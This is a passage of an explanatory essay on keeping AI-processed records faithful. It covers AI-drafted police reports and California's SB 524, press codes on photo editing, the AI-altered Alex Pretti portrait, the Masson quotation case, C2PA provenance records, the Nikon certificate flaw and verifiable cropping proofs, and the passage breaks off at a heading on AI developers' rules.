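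Suppose a driver says, "I had, like, one beer, maybe two." The software drafts "The driver admitted to drinking two beers", and the officer signs it. If a defence lawyer notices the discrepancy and the company's system keeps only the final report, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can check whether the officer or the software chose "admitted".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon, did not keep its original drafts. The group quoted an Axon manager who said the company had designed it that way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

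California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep them. Its main requirements are:

- The report must state that AI wrote it fully or in part, and identify the program.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- It must also keep a log of who used the AI and which video or audio the program worked from.

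The law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's own statement. This is fair to an officer who corrected a bad draft, and a lawyer can still compare the draft with the final report to see what the officer changed. If the officer changed nothing in a long report, the lawyer might reasonably ask how carefully the officer read it.

The disclosure is less useful than the draft. The same sentence goes on a report that AI wrote entirely and on one where it supplied a single paragraph, so readers can't tell which words to doubt. The "enhanced" label in the memory experiment had the same weakness. The signature also helps only if the officer checks the report carefully, and an officer at the end of a shift may be no more attentive than a doctor approving a scribe's note.

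If the software misheard the driver, the error will appear in both the first draft and the final report, so comparing them won't reveal it. Only the footage, which is the original record, can show what the driver said, so the log of source recordings is at least as valuable as the draft. But the log is useful only if the agency keeps the footage, and many agencies delete video after a set period.

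### Ontario's rules on electronic records

Under Ontario's Evidence Act, a party authenticates an electronic record with evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what the party claims, which is much the same low standard as in the United States. But the Act takes a different approach to originals and doesn't require the original file, which is hard to identify because computers copy everything they store. A party can instead prove the integrity of the record, for example with evidence about the system that stored it.

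This works well for emails and bank records, where the main danger is that someone altered the file later. It is less suited to a processed version of a record, which may be wrong before it is stored. For example, a scribe may write "no masses found" after a consultation in which nobody mentioned masses, and the clinic's computer will then store the incorrect note unchanged.

Ontario is adding rules for civil cases that will cover both acknowledged AI evidence and deepfakes, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). Wilbur reported on 3 November that the text was due that month. The American committee is considering the same two problems in separate drafts and has adopted neither so far.

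### When nobody objects

Much of this applies easily to AI products outside court. A clinic could keep the audio for as long as a doctor might rely on the note. A patient could have the right to hear it, just as an opposing party can examine the originals behind a summary. A rough transcript would be good enough for finding the right minute of a recording, but anyone who wanted to quote a participant or change a prescription would have to listen to that minute. Keeping medical recordings has risks, though, because hackers can steal them and patients may speak less freely if they know the clinic will keep what they say.

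The opposing party is the harder part of the court process to copy elsewhere. A federal judge doesn't normally check a transcript against a recording unless a party complains, and that party needs the recording, a reason to doubt the transcript and the money to pursue the complaint. When someone reads an AI summary at work, there is usually no opposing party to challenge it, and the person it describes may never see it.

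Courts can miss a fabrication when nobody raises the issue. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a person was indicted based on audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated and given to the government. Nobody has established whether AI was involved. The government later had the case dismissed. The court file contains neither an explanation for the dismissal nor a ruling on whether the material was authentic. The fabrication came out in open court only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice, and the rules committee learned of it because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

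## What do press codes allow editors to change?

Courts mostly wait for someone to object to an altered record. Newspaper readers rarely have the original for comparison, so news organisations write codes that set out in advance what photographers and editors may change.

Four organisations have codes that show the range of rules: the news agencies Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, the US National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), and World Press Photo, an Amsterdam foundation that runs a leading news photography contest.

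### Permitted tools and forbidden effects

Some rules list the operations a photographer may use, such as cropping. Others prohibit any change that misleads the viewer, whatever operation produced it.

The Associated Press's *Telling the Story*, which sets out the agency's standards, permits cropping, dodging and burning (lightening or darkening parts of a picture), conversion to black and white, removal of sensor dust and scratches, and normal toning (adjusting brightness, contrast and colour). It limits all of these to what is "minimally necessary for clear and accurate reproduction", and forbids toning that substantially alters the original scene.

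*The use of Photoshop* (2015) reproduces Reuters' more specific rules for photographers, which ban adding to or deleting from the subject matter, as well as "excessive" lightening, darkening, blurring or colour changes. In the field, photographers should only crop, resize and adjust levels, which set the overall range from dark to light, and should leave other work to the picture desk where possible. In 2007, after a freelancer added smoke to a photograph of Beirut, Reuters also limited sharpening to 300% with a radius of 0.3, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*.

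Under the NPPA's code, an edit's effect determines whether it is allowed. The code, as reproduced in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, forbids manipulation that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects. The French agency AFP has a similar test.

A list of permitted edits is easier to follow than an effect test, but it can allow a misleading change and forbid a harmless one. Every code allows cropping, though cropping an armed man out of a picture of a frightened crowd could completely change its meaning. Removing a paper cup from the same picture by cloning (copying nearby pavement over it) would mislead almost nobody, yet a photographer could lose a job for it. An effect test would treat both edits sensibly if the person applying it had good judgement and knew the full circumstances.

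The codes also disagree about small edits such as removing red eye. Getty Images allows it, according to the University of South Wales' *How news organisations decide whether a photo is ‘too edited’*, but AP forbids it. Red eye appears when the flash reflects off the back of the eye, so the camera records red pupils that nobody in the room saw. Removing the red makes the photo less faithful to what the camera recorded but more accurate about how the person looked.

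### A dark face, a cable and a blur

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of the patient with the tablets outside the courthouse. The patient's face is in shadow, a cable crosses the sky, and the picture is slightly blurred. The photographer wants to use AI to brighten the face, remove the cable and sharpen the picture.

| Code | Brightening the face | Removing the cable | AI sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
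| AP | Allowed if minimal | Banned | Banned if generative AI adds or removes elements (2023 rule) |
| Reuters (2007–2015 rules) | Allowed unless excessive | Banned | No specific rule, but added detail would break the ban on additions |
| NPPA (code and 2024 contest rules) | Allowed within normal limits | Banned if it could mislead | Banned if it significantly alters content |
| World Press Photo (2026 rules) | Allowed unless it hides information | Banned, except by cropping | AI enlarging tools banned, limited noise reduction allowed |

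Removing the cable is the easiest case to judge. *Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), a study for World Press Photo, found a global consensus that adding or removing content is always unacceptable in news pictures. The NPPA's code leaves a little room for argument, since a photographer could say that a missing cable misleads nobody, but under the code, photographers should also preserve a picture's content.

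World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* allows a photographer to crop out a distracting object at the edge of a picture, but not to paint over one that cropping can't reach. Either edit may hide a cable from the viewer, but cropping only shows less of the scene, while painting adds sky that the camera never recorded.

Brightening the face is harder to judge because whether it is allowed depends on the degree. The NPPA's contest rules, published on the entry platform Picter, count toning as manipulation if it significantly alters content by "obscuring, enhancing or diminishing" elements. World Press Photo's rule mentions only obscuring or eliminating them. A photographer who brightened the patient's face until it dominated the picture might therefore break the NPPA's rule but not World Press Photo's.

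The codes differ most on AI sharpening. Ordinary sharpening increases the contrast along edges already in the picture, whereas many AI tools predict detail that the camera did not capture. World Press Photo bans Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI by name because they "introduce new information". The company behind Topaz Photo AI also made the video program used in *Puloka*, where the judge needed expert testimony to decide whether to admit the enhanced video, while photographers entering the contest can check its list of banned tools.

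A list of named tools soon goes out of date, so World Press Photo adds a general test. AI tools must not introduce information, remove information the camera captured, or significantly change the image as a whole. This test isn't easy to apply either. The contest allows limited AI noise reduction, but the software has to estimate what the noise covered. The organisers and the jury decide how much is acceptable. World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions* again rules out generative fill and fully generated images for the 2027 contest.

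In August 2023, Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* announced AP guidance that bars using generative AI to "add or subtract any elements" in photos, video or audio (quoted in Poynter, 2023). The wedding ring in the enhanced still of the Pretti shooting was clearly an added element. It is less clear whether the rule covers slightly crisper eyelashes or a more regular weave on a jacket.

### When toning becomes manipulation

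Photographers have long complained that the rules on toning are arbitrary. In 2010 World Press Photo disqualified a prizewinner, Stepan Rudik, for erasing part of a foot from the background of a picture. He had also cropped the picture heavily and converted it to black and white, which the rules allowed. Sterile Eye's *Rules of Manipulation* (2011) reports Rudik's argument that removing all the colour could be considered a large manipulation.

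Rudik had a point, because World Press Photo still lets photographers discard every colour in a scene but not shift the colours far from the originals. The best defence of this rule is that viewers can see that a black-and-white photograph leaves out the colours, but if a grey sky has been turned blue, they will assume the weather was good. The NPPA's contest rules give this change to the sky as an example of manipulation.

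Another complaint is that photographers can't tell where to stop from words such as "minor" and "excessive", which Campbell found in codes around the world. World Press Photo's test is more definite because it depends on whether information is lost. A photographer may darken a wall, but not so much that a person standing there disappears, because that amounts to removing the person. AP likewise forbids darkening a background until it vanishes.

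However, checking for lost information won't catch every misleading edit. In 1994 *Time* darkened a police photograph of O. J. Simpson for its cover. Critics said the darker skin made him look more menacing, although the magazine had not removed or hidden anything important. Editors have to consider what a picture implies about a person as well as what remains visible.

There is also no perfectly neutral picture to measure changes against. A camera can save a *RAW* file, which contains largely unprocessed sensor data, or a JPEG, in which the camera's software has already set the contrast, colour and sharpness. In November 2015 Reuters told freelancers to send only pictures that the camera had originally saved as JPEGs, with minimal processing, according to The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015). The rule removed many opportunities for photographers to alter an image, but it also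 treated a picture shaped by the camera maker's choices as the original.

### Asking for the original file

World Press Photo introduced its first rule on manipulation in 2009 and has required original files since 2014, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. It therefore doesn't rely on photographers to report their own edits.

World Press Photo's *Verification process* explains how the checks worked for the 2026 contest. The organisers asked for the camera's own files only for entries that had reached the later rounds, so they did not have to examine every submission. Photographers had to send one of the following:

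- the RAW file
- the original JPEG, with the three frames taken before it and the three taken after
- for a phone, the unedited picture sent directly from the phone, with the same six neighbouring frames
- for film, an unprocessed scan and a contact sheet showing at least seven frames.

The extra frames presumably make cheating harder, because a photographer who painted out the cable and submitted the edited JPEG as the original would also have to remove the cable from the pictures taken just before and after. Anyone who can't supply the files is disqualified, even if the picture doesn't look suspicious.

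Two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. If they find that someone has added, moved or removed content, the organisers exclude the entry themselves. The organisers send questions about toning to the international jury, which decides whether the change is significant. This division makes sense because comparing two files can show that the cable is missing, but deciding whether a shadow is too dark takes judgement.

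In 2015 World Press Photo checked late-round entries and disqualified 20 for adding or removing details, according to Adorama's *World Press Photo Addresses Ethics of Digital Photo Manipulation*. News reports at the time put the share at about a fifth of entries in the second-to-last round. Many of the changes seem to have been trivial. At a forum that May, the foundation's managing director showed similar examples, including a window toned black and a cigarette butt removed.

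That figure shows that professionals made forbidden changes even though they knew the organisers would ask for their original files, and that juries looking only at the finished pictures let those changes through. It doesn't measure how often newspapers publish altered photographs, because photographers may polish a contest entry more than a picture they have to file in ten minutes, and the juries had already chosen these entries for their visual impact.

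A photo can match its original file exactly even if the photographer staged the scene or named the wrong town in the caption. World Press Photo therefore has outside researchers check the dates, places and circumstances of the winning photos, and photographers must disclose in the caption any directions they gave.

### A family photograph without an original

News agencies often receive pictures from people who don't have to supply the original. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty distributed it, then withdrew it within hours after noticing signs of editing, such as a misaligned part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve.

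Catherine apologised the next day and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing. The palace did not release the unedited version.

According to the University of South Wales article, the withdrawal meant only that the picture fell short of the agencies' standards, not that it was fake or made by AI. A badly edited sleeve wouldn't matter in most family photographs, but Catherine had been out of public view since an operation in January, and many people were looking at the picture for evidence of how she was. Without the original, the agencies couldn't tell whether she had tidied a sleeve or combined faces from several photographs, but they didn't need to know that to withdraw the picture.

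### The portrait of Alex Pretti

In January 2026 the US news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, broadcast an AI-altered portrait of Alex Pretti. The portrait is a different image from the enhanced still of his shooting.

The original was Alex Pretti's official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he worked. The version in circulation was a photograph of that photograph, so its quality was poor. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets*, an unknown person ran it through a generative model to make it clearer. The model gave Pretti broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less prominent nose, and turned the embroidered lettering on his uniform into nonsense. Snopes also noted fuller hair and a wider face and neck.

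MS NOW showed the portrait on *Deadline: White House* on Monday 26 January, two days after Pretti's death. The podcaster Joe Rogan accused the channel of making Pretti handsome to win sympathy. But the channel had taken the picture from the internet, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW*, and a spokesperson told Snopes that the channel hadn't known it was altered. The *Daily Mail* and *International Business Times* ran the same image.

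If that account is right, a rule about what MS NOW's editors could do in Photoshop would not have helped, because the model had already changed the face and nobody there preferred the handsome version to the real one. The sharper copy may have spread because it looked better on a screen. AP's rule that staff must vet material from the internet and attribute it to its original source would have been more useful, because a producer who looked for that source could have found the government portrait and seen the difference in a few seconds.

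The correction was also incomplete. The editor's note on YouTube said that the channel had replaced the video's thumbnail because the old one was "an AI-enhanced image of Alex Pretti". Fox News reports that MS NOW also removed and re-edited the segment itself. The note mentioned only the thumbnail, although viewers had seen the portrait on television. It also did not explain how the face had changed, so people who remembered the broadcast could not learn from the note which features to disregard.

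### How much can a quotation change?

Press codes can also regulate quotations either by restricting particular edits or by assessing an edit's effect. AP takes the first approach and forbids its journalists to alter quotations, even to correct grammar. If a quotation is unclear, they can paraphrase it without quotation marks, and if it is too unclear to paraphrase, they should leave it out.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that the test for an altered quotation was whether the change had materially altered the speaker's meaning. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued for libel over quotations in an article by Janet Malcolm.

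Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he had changed his middle name because "it sounded better". On the tape, he said he "just liked" the new name. The Court found no material difference between the two statements.

In the other passage, Malcolm left words out. Masson had described a colleague who urged him to accept his dismissal from the Sigmund Freud Archives in silence. The colleague said this would be the honourable thing to do and would save face, and that the archives might eventually take him back. Masson said the colleague "had the wrong man". Malcolm omitted the inducements, so Masson seemed to be calling himself the wrong man to do something honourable. The Court thought a jury could find that the cut had materially changed his meaning, even though he had said the quoted words.

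Suppose a newspaper interviews the patient, who says again: "I, I stopped the tablets, well, most days, since March."

| Printed as the patient's words | Under AP's rule | Under the *Masson* test |
|---|---|---|
| "I stopped the tablets most days since March." | Altered | No material change in most stories |
| "I have skipped the tablets on most days since March." | Altered | Probably no material change |
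| "I stopped the tablets ... since March." | Not allowed, because the cut changes the meaning | Material change |

The first line is the clean transcript. Read strictly, AP's rule forbids even this much tidying, though the Court was willing to accept it. But the Court also counted the meaning a speaker conveys through their manner of speaking. In an article about whether the patient was evasive with the doctor, the "well" could matter a great deal.

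A lower court in *Masson* had applied a looser test, which let a writer put words in quotation marks if they were a rational interpretation of something ambiguous the speaker had said. The Supreme Court rejected this because quotation marks indicate the speaker's own words, not the writer's interpretation of them. The same objection applies to AI assistants that present a paraphrase as a quotation. When Perplexity replaced a union leader's "savage pay cuts" with "drastic pay reductions", the meaning hardly changed, so the quotation might well pass the Supreme Court's test. It would still break AP's rule, and a reader who repeated it would be misquoting her.

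*Masson* is a poor minimum standard for accuracy because a material change alone is not enough to win a libel suit. The altered words must also damage the person's reputation, and the writer must have known they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A jury found in Malcolm's favour in 1994.

### Rules that depend on a profession

The codes work largely because photographers who break them can lose their livelihoods. Reuters warned its photographers that it would dismiss them for materially altering a picture. In 2014, according to an article published by the Canadian Journalism Foundation, AP cut ties with a Pulitzer Prize-winning freelancer who had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a photograph from Syria.

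A strict rule spares an agency from arguing about each deletion and its customers from wondering which deletions it considered harmless, even if the rule seems harsh for such a small change. Not every code is binding. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US group, has been revising its century-old code this year, partly because of AI, but Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, notes that it is voluntary and unenforceable.

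People outside the profession face no such penalty. PetaPixel reports that the White House published an arrest photograph altered to show the protester Nekima Levy Armstrong crying, when her real expression was stoic. No editor could dismiss the person who altered it. A newspaper's code also doesn't bind a technology company that puts an AI-written headline on the newspaper's story.

The codes are also written for changes that a person makes after the camera has recorded the scene. Many phones now combine frames or add detail before they save the picture, so a photographer can follow every editing rule and still file an altered image. World Press Photo has tried to deal with this by restricting which camera modes phone photographers can use. Techyes' *Prestigious photo contest answers what is a photo* describes the restrictions, which allow the standard mode but not portrait mode or high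 dynamic range (HDR), which blends several exposures. They exclude some obvious processing, but a phone's standard mode also processes the image, and comparing an entry with the saved file can't show what the phone did before saving it.

Reporters face the same problem with transcripts. AP's AI guidelines, revised in July 2026, let its journalists use AI to transcribe speech and summarise documents as long as a journalist reviews the output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). A reporter who copies the patient's sentence exactly from a clean transcript will still publish an altered quotation. The reporter will catch the change in review only by playing the recording.

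## What can a provenance record prove?

A contest can make photographers hand over their original files, but people who see a picture online can rarely get the original. A provenance record is a partial substitute. It travels with a file and lists where the file came from and what people and programs did to it.

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project with more than 300 members. Its records are publicly called Content Credentials. According to C2PA (2025), they establish who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the history in it is true.

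### How the signing works

In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) calls the record a *manifest*. Version 2.4 has since appeared, according to imgkey's *Specifications index*.

A manifest contains statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. Two are required. One lists actions, such as creating or cropping the picture, and the other contains a *hash* that ties the manifest to the file.

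A hash is a short number that software calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the method C2PA recommends by default, it is always 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The manifest is usually stored inside the file, so the software leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation.

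The device or program then signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues a *certificate* that identifies the key's owner. Websites use the same kind of certificate to identify themselves to a browser.

Anyone can make a key and sign a file with it, so checking software also uses a *trust list* of approved authorities. C2PA's own list is for authorities that certify cameras and software, so their certificates can identify the camera or editing program but not the photographer. Checking software can also use other lists.

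The signer of a manifest vouches only for its "created" assertions and passes on the "gathered" ones. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* paraphrases a gathered assertion as "This was already present; I preserved it." If the photographer types in the name of the person in the picture, this should be a gathered assertion, and the camera's signature doesn't show that the name is correct.

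### One photograph from camera to newspaper

Suppose the photographer crops the news photograph of the patient outside the courthouse and sharpens it with AI, a newspaper publishes it, and every device and program along the way follows the standard.

| Step | What a reader can verify | What rests on the signer's word |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the picture | Nobody has changed the file since a certified camera signed it | That the camera captured this image, at the recorded time and place |
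| An editing program crops it | The camera's manifest is intact, and nobody has changed the cropped file since the program signed it | That the cropped picture came from the camera's file, and that cropping was the only edit |
| An AI program sharpens it | The earlier manifests are intact, and nobody has changed the sharpened file since the program signed it | What the program did, and whether it used generative AI |
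| The newspaper publishes it | This is the file the newspaper signed | The newspaper's own statements about the picture |

After the picture is cropped, the reader can verify less about it. The editing program lists the camera's file as an *ingredient*, the standard's term for source material, and copies the camera's manifest into the new file. But the hash in that manifest belongs to the uncropped picture, which the reader doesn't have. The specification states that checking software can't validate an ingredient's hash. The reader can confirm that the camera signed some picture, but has to trust the editing program's record that the cropped picture came from that one.

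The camera's manifest may include a thumbnail of the picture, covered by the camera's signature. The thumbnail would show an armed man whom the photographer had cropped out, but it is usually too small to show whether a digit was a 2 or a 3. Later signers can also delete some assertions from earlier manifests, though they have to declare the deletion and can't alter what remains.

The list of actions can be detailed. In a talk at a conference on photo metadata, Bray (2025) showed entries from Adobe Lightroom that included a sharpness setting of 52. The entry for the crop said only "Rotated Crop", so a reader would learn that someone had cropped the picture but not what they had removed. C2PA recommends that programs declare whether their list of actions is complete, but readers have to trust the signer about that too.

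AI sharpening is harder to describe. docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, a code library for writing these records, defines "filtered" as a change to appearance and "edited" as a change that affects the picture's "editorial" meaning. By these definitions, a program that sharpens a brick wall has filtered the picture, and one that adds a wedding ring has edited it. The developer may well have picked one label for every picture the program processes. A separate field can record that a picture combines captured and AI-generated material, which would be more useful to an editor applying a rule against added detail.

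The newspaper might also remove the picture's earlier history, for example to protect the photographer. C2PA's guidance for developers generally advises against replacing a file's existing manifests, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove everything about capture and editing and leave only its own details. Readers would then have to trust the newspaper, much as they do when it prints a picture on paper.

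Even the camera's signature has limits. If someone photographs a screen, the camera can correctly record that it took a picture, whatever the screen was showing. If a phone adds craters to a photo of the moon before saving the file, the hash will include those craters. An outside service can add a trusted time stamp, which shows that the file existed by a certain time, but if someone photographs an old print today, the new file will get today's date.

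### The Nikon camera that signed someone else's picture

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera that added an authenticity service based on C2PA. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trust in their work.

Eight days later, on 4 September, Nikon confirmed a problem with the service, according to an email to users reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon had suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

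The hash matched the file, the signature came from a real Nikon camera and the certificate was genuine, but the statement that this camera had taken the picture was false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the general point that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the statements since a particular key signed them, but not that they are true.

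After the certificates were revoked, cameras that already had the new software kept signing pictures until they next connected to Nikon's online service, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Online verification tools accepted those pictures because, by default, they didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. Nikon couldn't change other people's tools, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out.

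C2PA recommends recording a certificate's status in the manifest when signing, but this needs an internet connection, which a camera in the field may lack. Revoking all the certificates also cast doubt on authentic photographs from the same cameras, because nothing in a certificate distinguishes them from the false ones.

Nikon does not appear to have announced that the service has resumed. Other makers have continued with similar work. In May, Canon (2026) began introducing a C2PA system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It issues certificates, adds trusted time stamps and checks the history of pictures from two of the company's cameras. Nothing suggests that it shares Nikon's flaw, but its users also depend on the maker to have engineered the system correctly.

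### When the record is missing

Most pictures have no manifest, and those that do can easily lose it. Social media platforms routinely resize and recompress images, and according to C2PA's guidance, platforms that don't support the standard often remove or corrupt the manifest in the process. Even if the manifest survives, recompression changes the image's bytes, so the hash no longer matches although the picture looks the same.

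In February, C2PA (2026) said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure counts organisations using the standard, so it doesn't measure how often a record reaches the reader. There seems to be no systematic test from 2026 of which platforms keep and display the data.

A missing provenance record proves nothing about a picture. The camera may be too old to create one, a platform may have removed it, or someone may have deleted it to hide an AI edit. Treating pictures without records as suspect would be unfair to bystanders with ordinary phones, who filmed some of the most important evidence of the Pretti shooting.

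C2PA supports two ways of finding a lost record, provided someone has stored a copy online. The signer can add an invisible watermark to the picture, containing a number that leads to the stored copy. Or software can calculate a *fingerprint* from the picture's appearance and search for near matches, which C2PA recommends a person then check.

The same search can expose a substituted record. C2PA's guidance describes a hypothetical case in which a man takes another person's video of civil unrest, replaces its manifest with his own and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches with the video's fingerprint and finds the original manifest, time-stamped years earlier.

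Both methods have to tolerate small changes to work on a recompressed picture, which makes them poor tests of fidelity. A fingerprint that is unaffected by compression could easily be unaffected when a 2 becomes a 3. The specification forbids using either method in place of the exact hash.

### Accurate records of misleading pictures

A complete manifest for the enhanced still of the Pretti shooting would have listed the video frame as its source and a generative AI program as the editor. Every entry would have been true, but the object in Pretti's hand would still have looked like a gun.

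The manifest could still have prevented some of the harm. Senator Durbin's staff would have learned from a label that the image was edited, and could have seen in a thumbnail how dark and blurred the source frame was. This depends on the record surviving on social media and on somebody opening it.

A provenance record is less likely to raise suspicion when the edit is an ordinary crop. The label "cropped" applies equally to harmless and misleading crops, and C2PA leaves the reader, or an editor with a list of permitted changes, to judge which kind it is. The record is most useful for tracing a picture back to the original. A valid signature may also help to authenticate a picture in court, but it doesn't settle what the picture shows.

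### Proving a crop

The newspaper reader had to trust the editing program because the camera's hash covered only the original file. Cryptographers have found ways to make that trust unnecessary for some kinds of edit.

Cropping alone has a fairly simple solution. Suppose a camera divides a picture of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels into 2,400 square tiles, hashes each tile together with its position, and signs the list of hashes. The photographer publishes the 600 tiles in the middle, along with the signed list. Anyone can hash the published tiles and find those hashes in the list, which proves that the tiles are exactly what the camera signed, in the right places. Anyone can also see that 1,800 tiles are missing, but not what those tiles showed. At 32 bytes per hash, the list adds about 77 kilobytes to the file.

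This fails if the photographer brightens the picture, because the hash of every tile changes. A *zero-knowledge proof* can cover such edits. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the statement is:

there is an original image O, and there are settings s, such that the camera signed hash(O) and the published image = edit(O, s)

The settings for a crop are the corners of a rectangle, and the setting for brightening is an amount. The editing program needs the original to make the proof, but a reader can check the proof with only the published picture and the camera's public key. If the photographer had painted out the cable above the courthouse, no rectangle or brightness setting would turn the original into the published picture, so the program couldn't produce a valid proof.

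Naveh and Tromer's PhotoProof introduced this approach in 2016. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), PhotoProof can cover cropping, flipping, rotation and changes of brightness. The designer chooses which edits to allow, much like a press code's list of permitted tools, but the limits are enforced mathematically. Like such a list, the system would still allow a misleading crop.

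Later systems let photographers reveal less. *ZK-IMG* (2022) can hide the edited picture as well as the original. A photographer in danger could publish only a hash and a proof, then release the picture months later and show that it existed when the hash was published. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates a proof that a picture's recorded location lies within a given distance of a landmark, without revealing the exact location. The proof does not establish that the recorded location is correct.

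The main obstacle has been the amount of computation the proof requires. A 24-megapixel colour picture contains 72 million values, and the proof normally has to account for all of them, because the camera's hash covers the whole picture even if the photographer publishes only a corner. One successor to PhotoProof was 100 times faster and could handle high-definition images on ordinary computers, according to the *Framework* paper. VerITAS, from 2024, handles large images and works with C2PA signatures.

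*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) reports that VerITAS still needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth, and finds that proofs of this general type are large and slow to check. It compares them with its own signatures for JPEG files, which need fewer resources but are built for cropping. A newspaper that mainly crops pictures might reasonably prefer these signatures.

Researchers have also proposed similar proofs for sound, which rely on a microphone that signs its recordings. If the doctor's lawyer released a clip of the patient saying "I stopped the tablets", such a proof could confirm that the clip was an exact excerpt from the consultation, but it wouldn't reveal words left out of the clip, such as "most days".

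### Why a fair summary is harder to prove

To prove that an edit was permitted, a computer needs a rule that gives the same answer every time. For a crop, the rule is that each pixel in the published picture must equal the corresponding pixel in the original.

For a summary, the rule would have to accept "Patient reports missing the tablets on most days since March" and reject "Patient stopped the medication in March". That would require a formula for determining which details matter to the particular reader, and nobody has written one.

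A developer could instead try to prove that a named model produced the summary from this transcript with these instructions. That would rule out later tampering, but the model that silently reversed the leaflet's advice on babies' sleep would still pass, because the reversal was its output. Similarly, proof that a particular AI program sharpened a picture wouldn't show that the gun in it was really there. Proof that a second model had approved the summary would only be as reliable as that model's judgement.

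Some changes to text do have exact rules. Software can check that a quotation appears word for word in a transcript. It could also check a clean transcript, if the rule allowed it to differ from the verbatim one only by leaving out immediate repeats and words from a fixed list of fillers:

| Clean transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| I stopped the tablets most days since March | Passes: only the repeated "I" and the filler "well" are missing |
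| I stopped the tablets since March | Fails: "most days" is not on the list |
| I have skipped the tablets on most days since March | Fails: it contains words the patient did not say |

Applying this rule to text is much like cropping an image, and it would catch the omission that matters most in the patient's sentence. But it would also let someone shorten "I don't feel well" to "I don't feel", because "well" is on the list. The rule also only compares one transcript with another, so it can't detect errors already in the verbatim transcript, such as a sentence the recogniser invented or a whispered one it missed. No equally simple rule can compare that transcript with the sound.

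### What a record for a medical note could contain

Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification supports plain text by embedding the manifest in it as invisible characters. To verify the text, software removes those characters, converts the remaining text to a standard form, and compares its hash with the signed one.

The signature covers the whole text. If a doctor copies one sentence of a signed summary into a letter, the check will fail or the sentence will arrive without a manifest. This could happen often, because people use summaries by copying parts of them. Under the specification, checking software should report, where possible, that the text looks like a fragment of a longer text.

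For fidelity, a signature on the finished text matters less than a route back to the record. Suppose an AI scribe writes "Patient stopped the medication in March." A useful provenance record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Hash of the audio file | Confirming that a copy of the audio is the one the scribe used |
| Transcript | Verbatim, second version, corrected by a nurse | Finding out whether the error arose in transcription or in summarising |
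| Model | Name and exact version | Finding other notes by the same model if it proves unreliable |
| Instructions | "One line for the file. I think this patient has come off the drug." | Seeing that the doctor suggested the answer |
| Source passage | 4 min 12 s to 4 min 17 s | Playing five seconds of audio and hearing "most days" |
| Later changes | None | Seeing that the doctor approved the draft as it stood |

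C2PA already supports much of this. A manifest can list source files, name the software that made the file and include the prompt given to a generative model. It can also point to part of a document or recording, and developers can define their own assertions. Developers would still have to link each statement to its source passage and persuade the makers of AI scribes and patient-record systems to display the links.

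The link to the source passage is probably the most valuable entry, because it lets someone check a statement in a few seconds instead of replaying the whole consultation. The link doesn't prove that the statement is faithful. Software can confirm that the passage exists, but a model that misread the patient may also link to the wrong passage, and a busy doctor may see a link and assume that it supports the statement.

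Links also don't reveal omissions, since a statement missing from the note has no link. A system could help by showing the parts of the recording that no statement in the note links to. Most would be greetings and small talk, but one might be a mention of chest pain.

Keeping this information creates privacy risks. The instructions may include details about the patient, and even a hash can reveal a short text. Someone who suspects that a note reads "Patient stopped the medication in March" can hash that sentence and check for a match. Adding random data before hashing prevents such checks, and C2PA supports this for manifest entries.

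Nor can a hash replace the recording. If the clinic deletes the audio, nobody can use the hash to recover what the patient said.

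## How can fidelity be specified and audited?

An auditor can use a provenance record to trace a medical note back to the recording, but still needs a written rule for deciding whether the note is faithful. The companies that make the leading models have published relevant rules, and a European law now has requirements that depend on how much an AI system changes its input. Neither the rules nor the law is specific enough to settle how the note should treat the words "most days".

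### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

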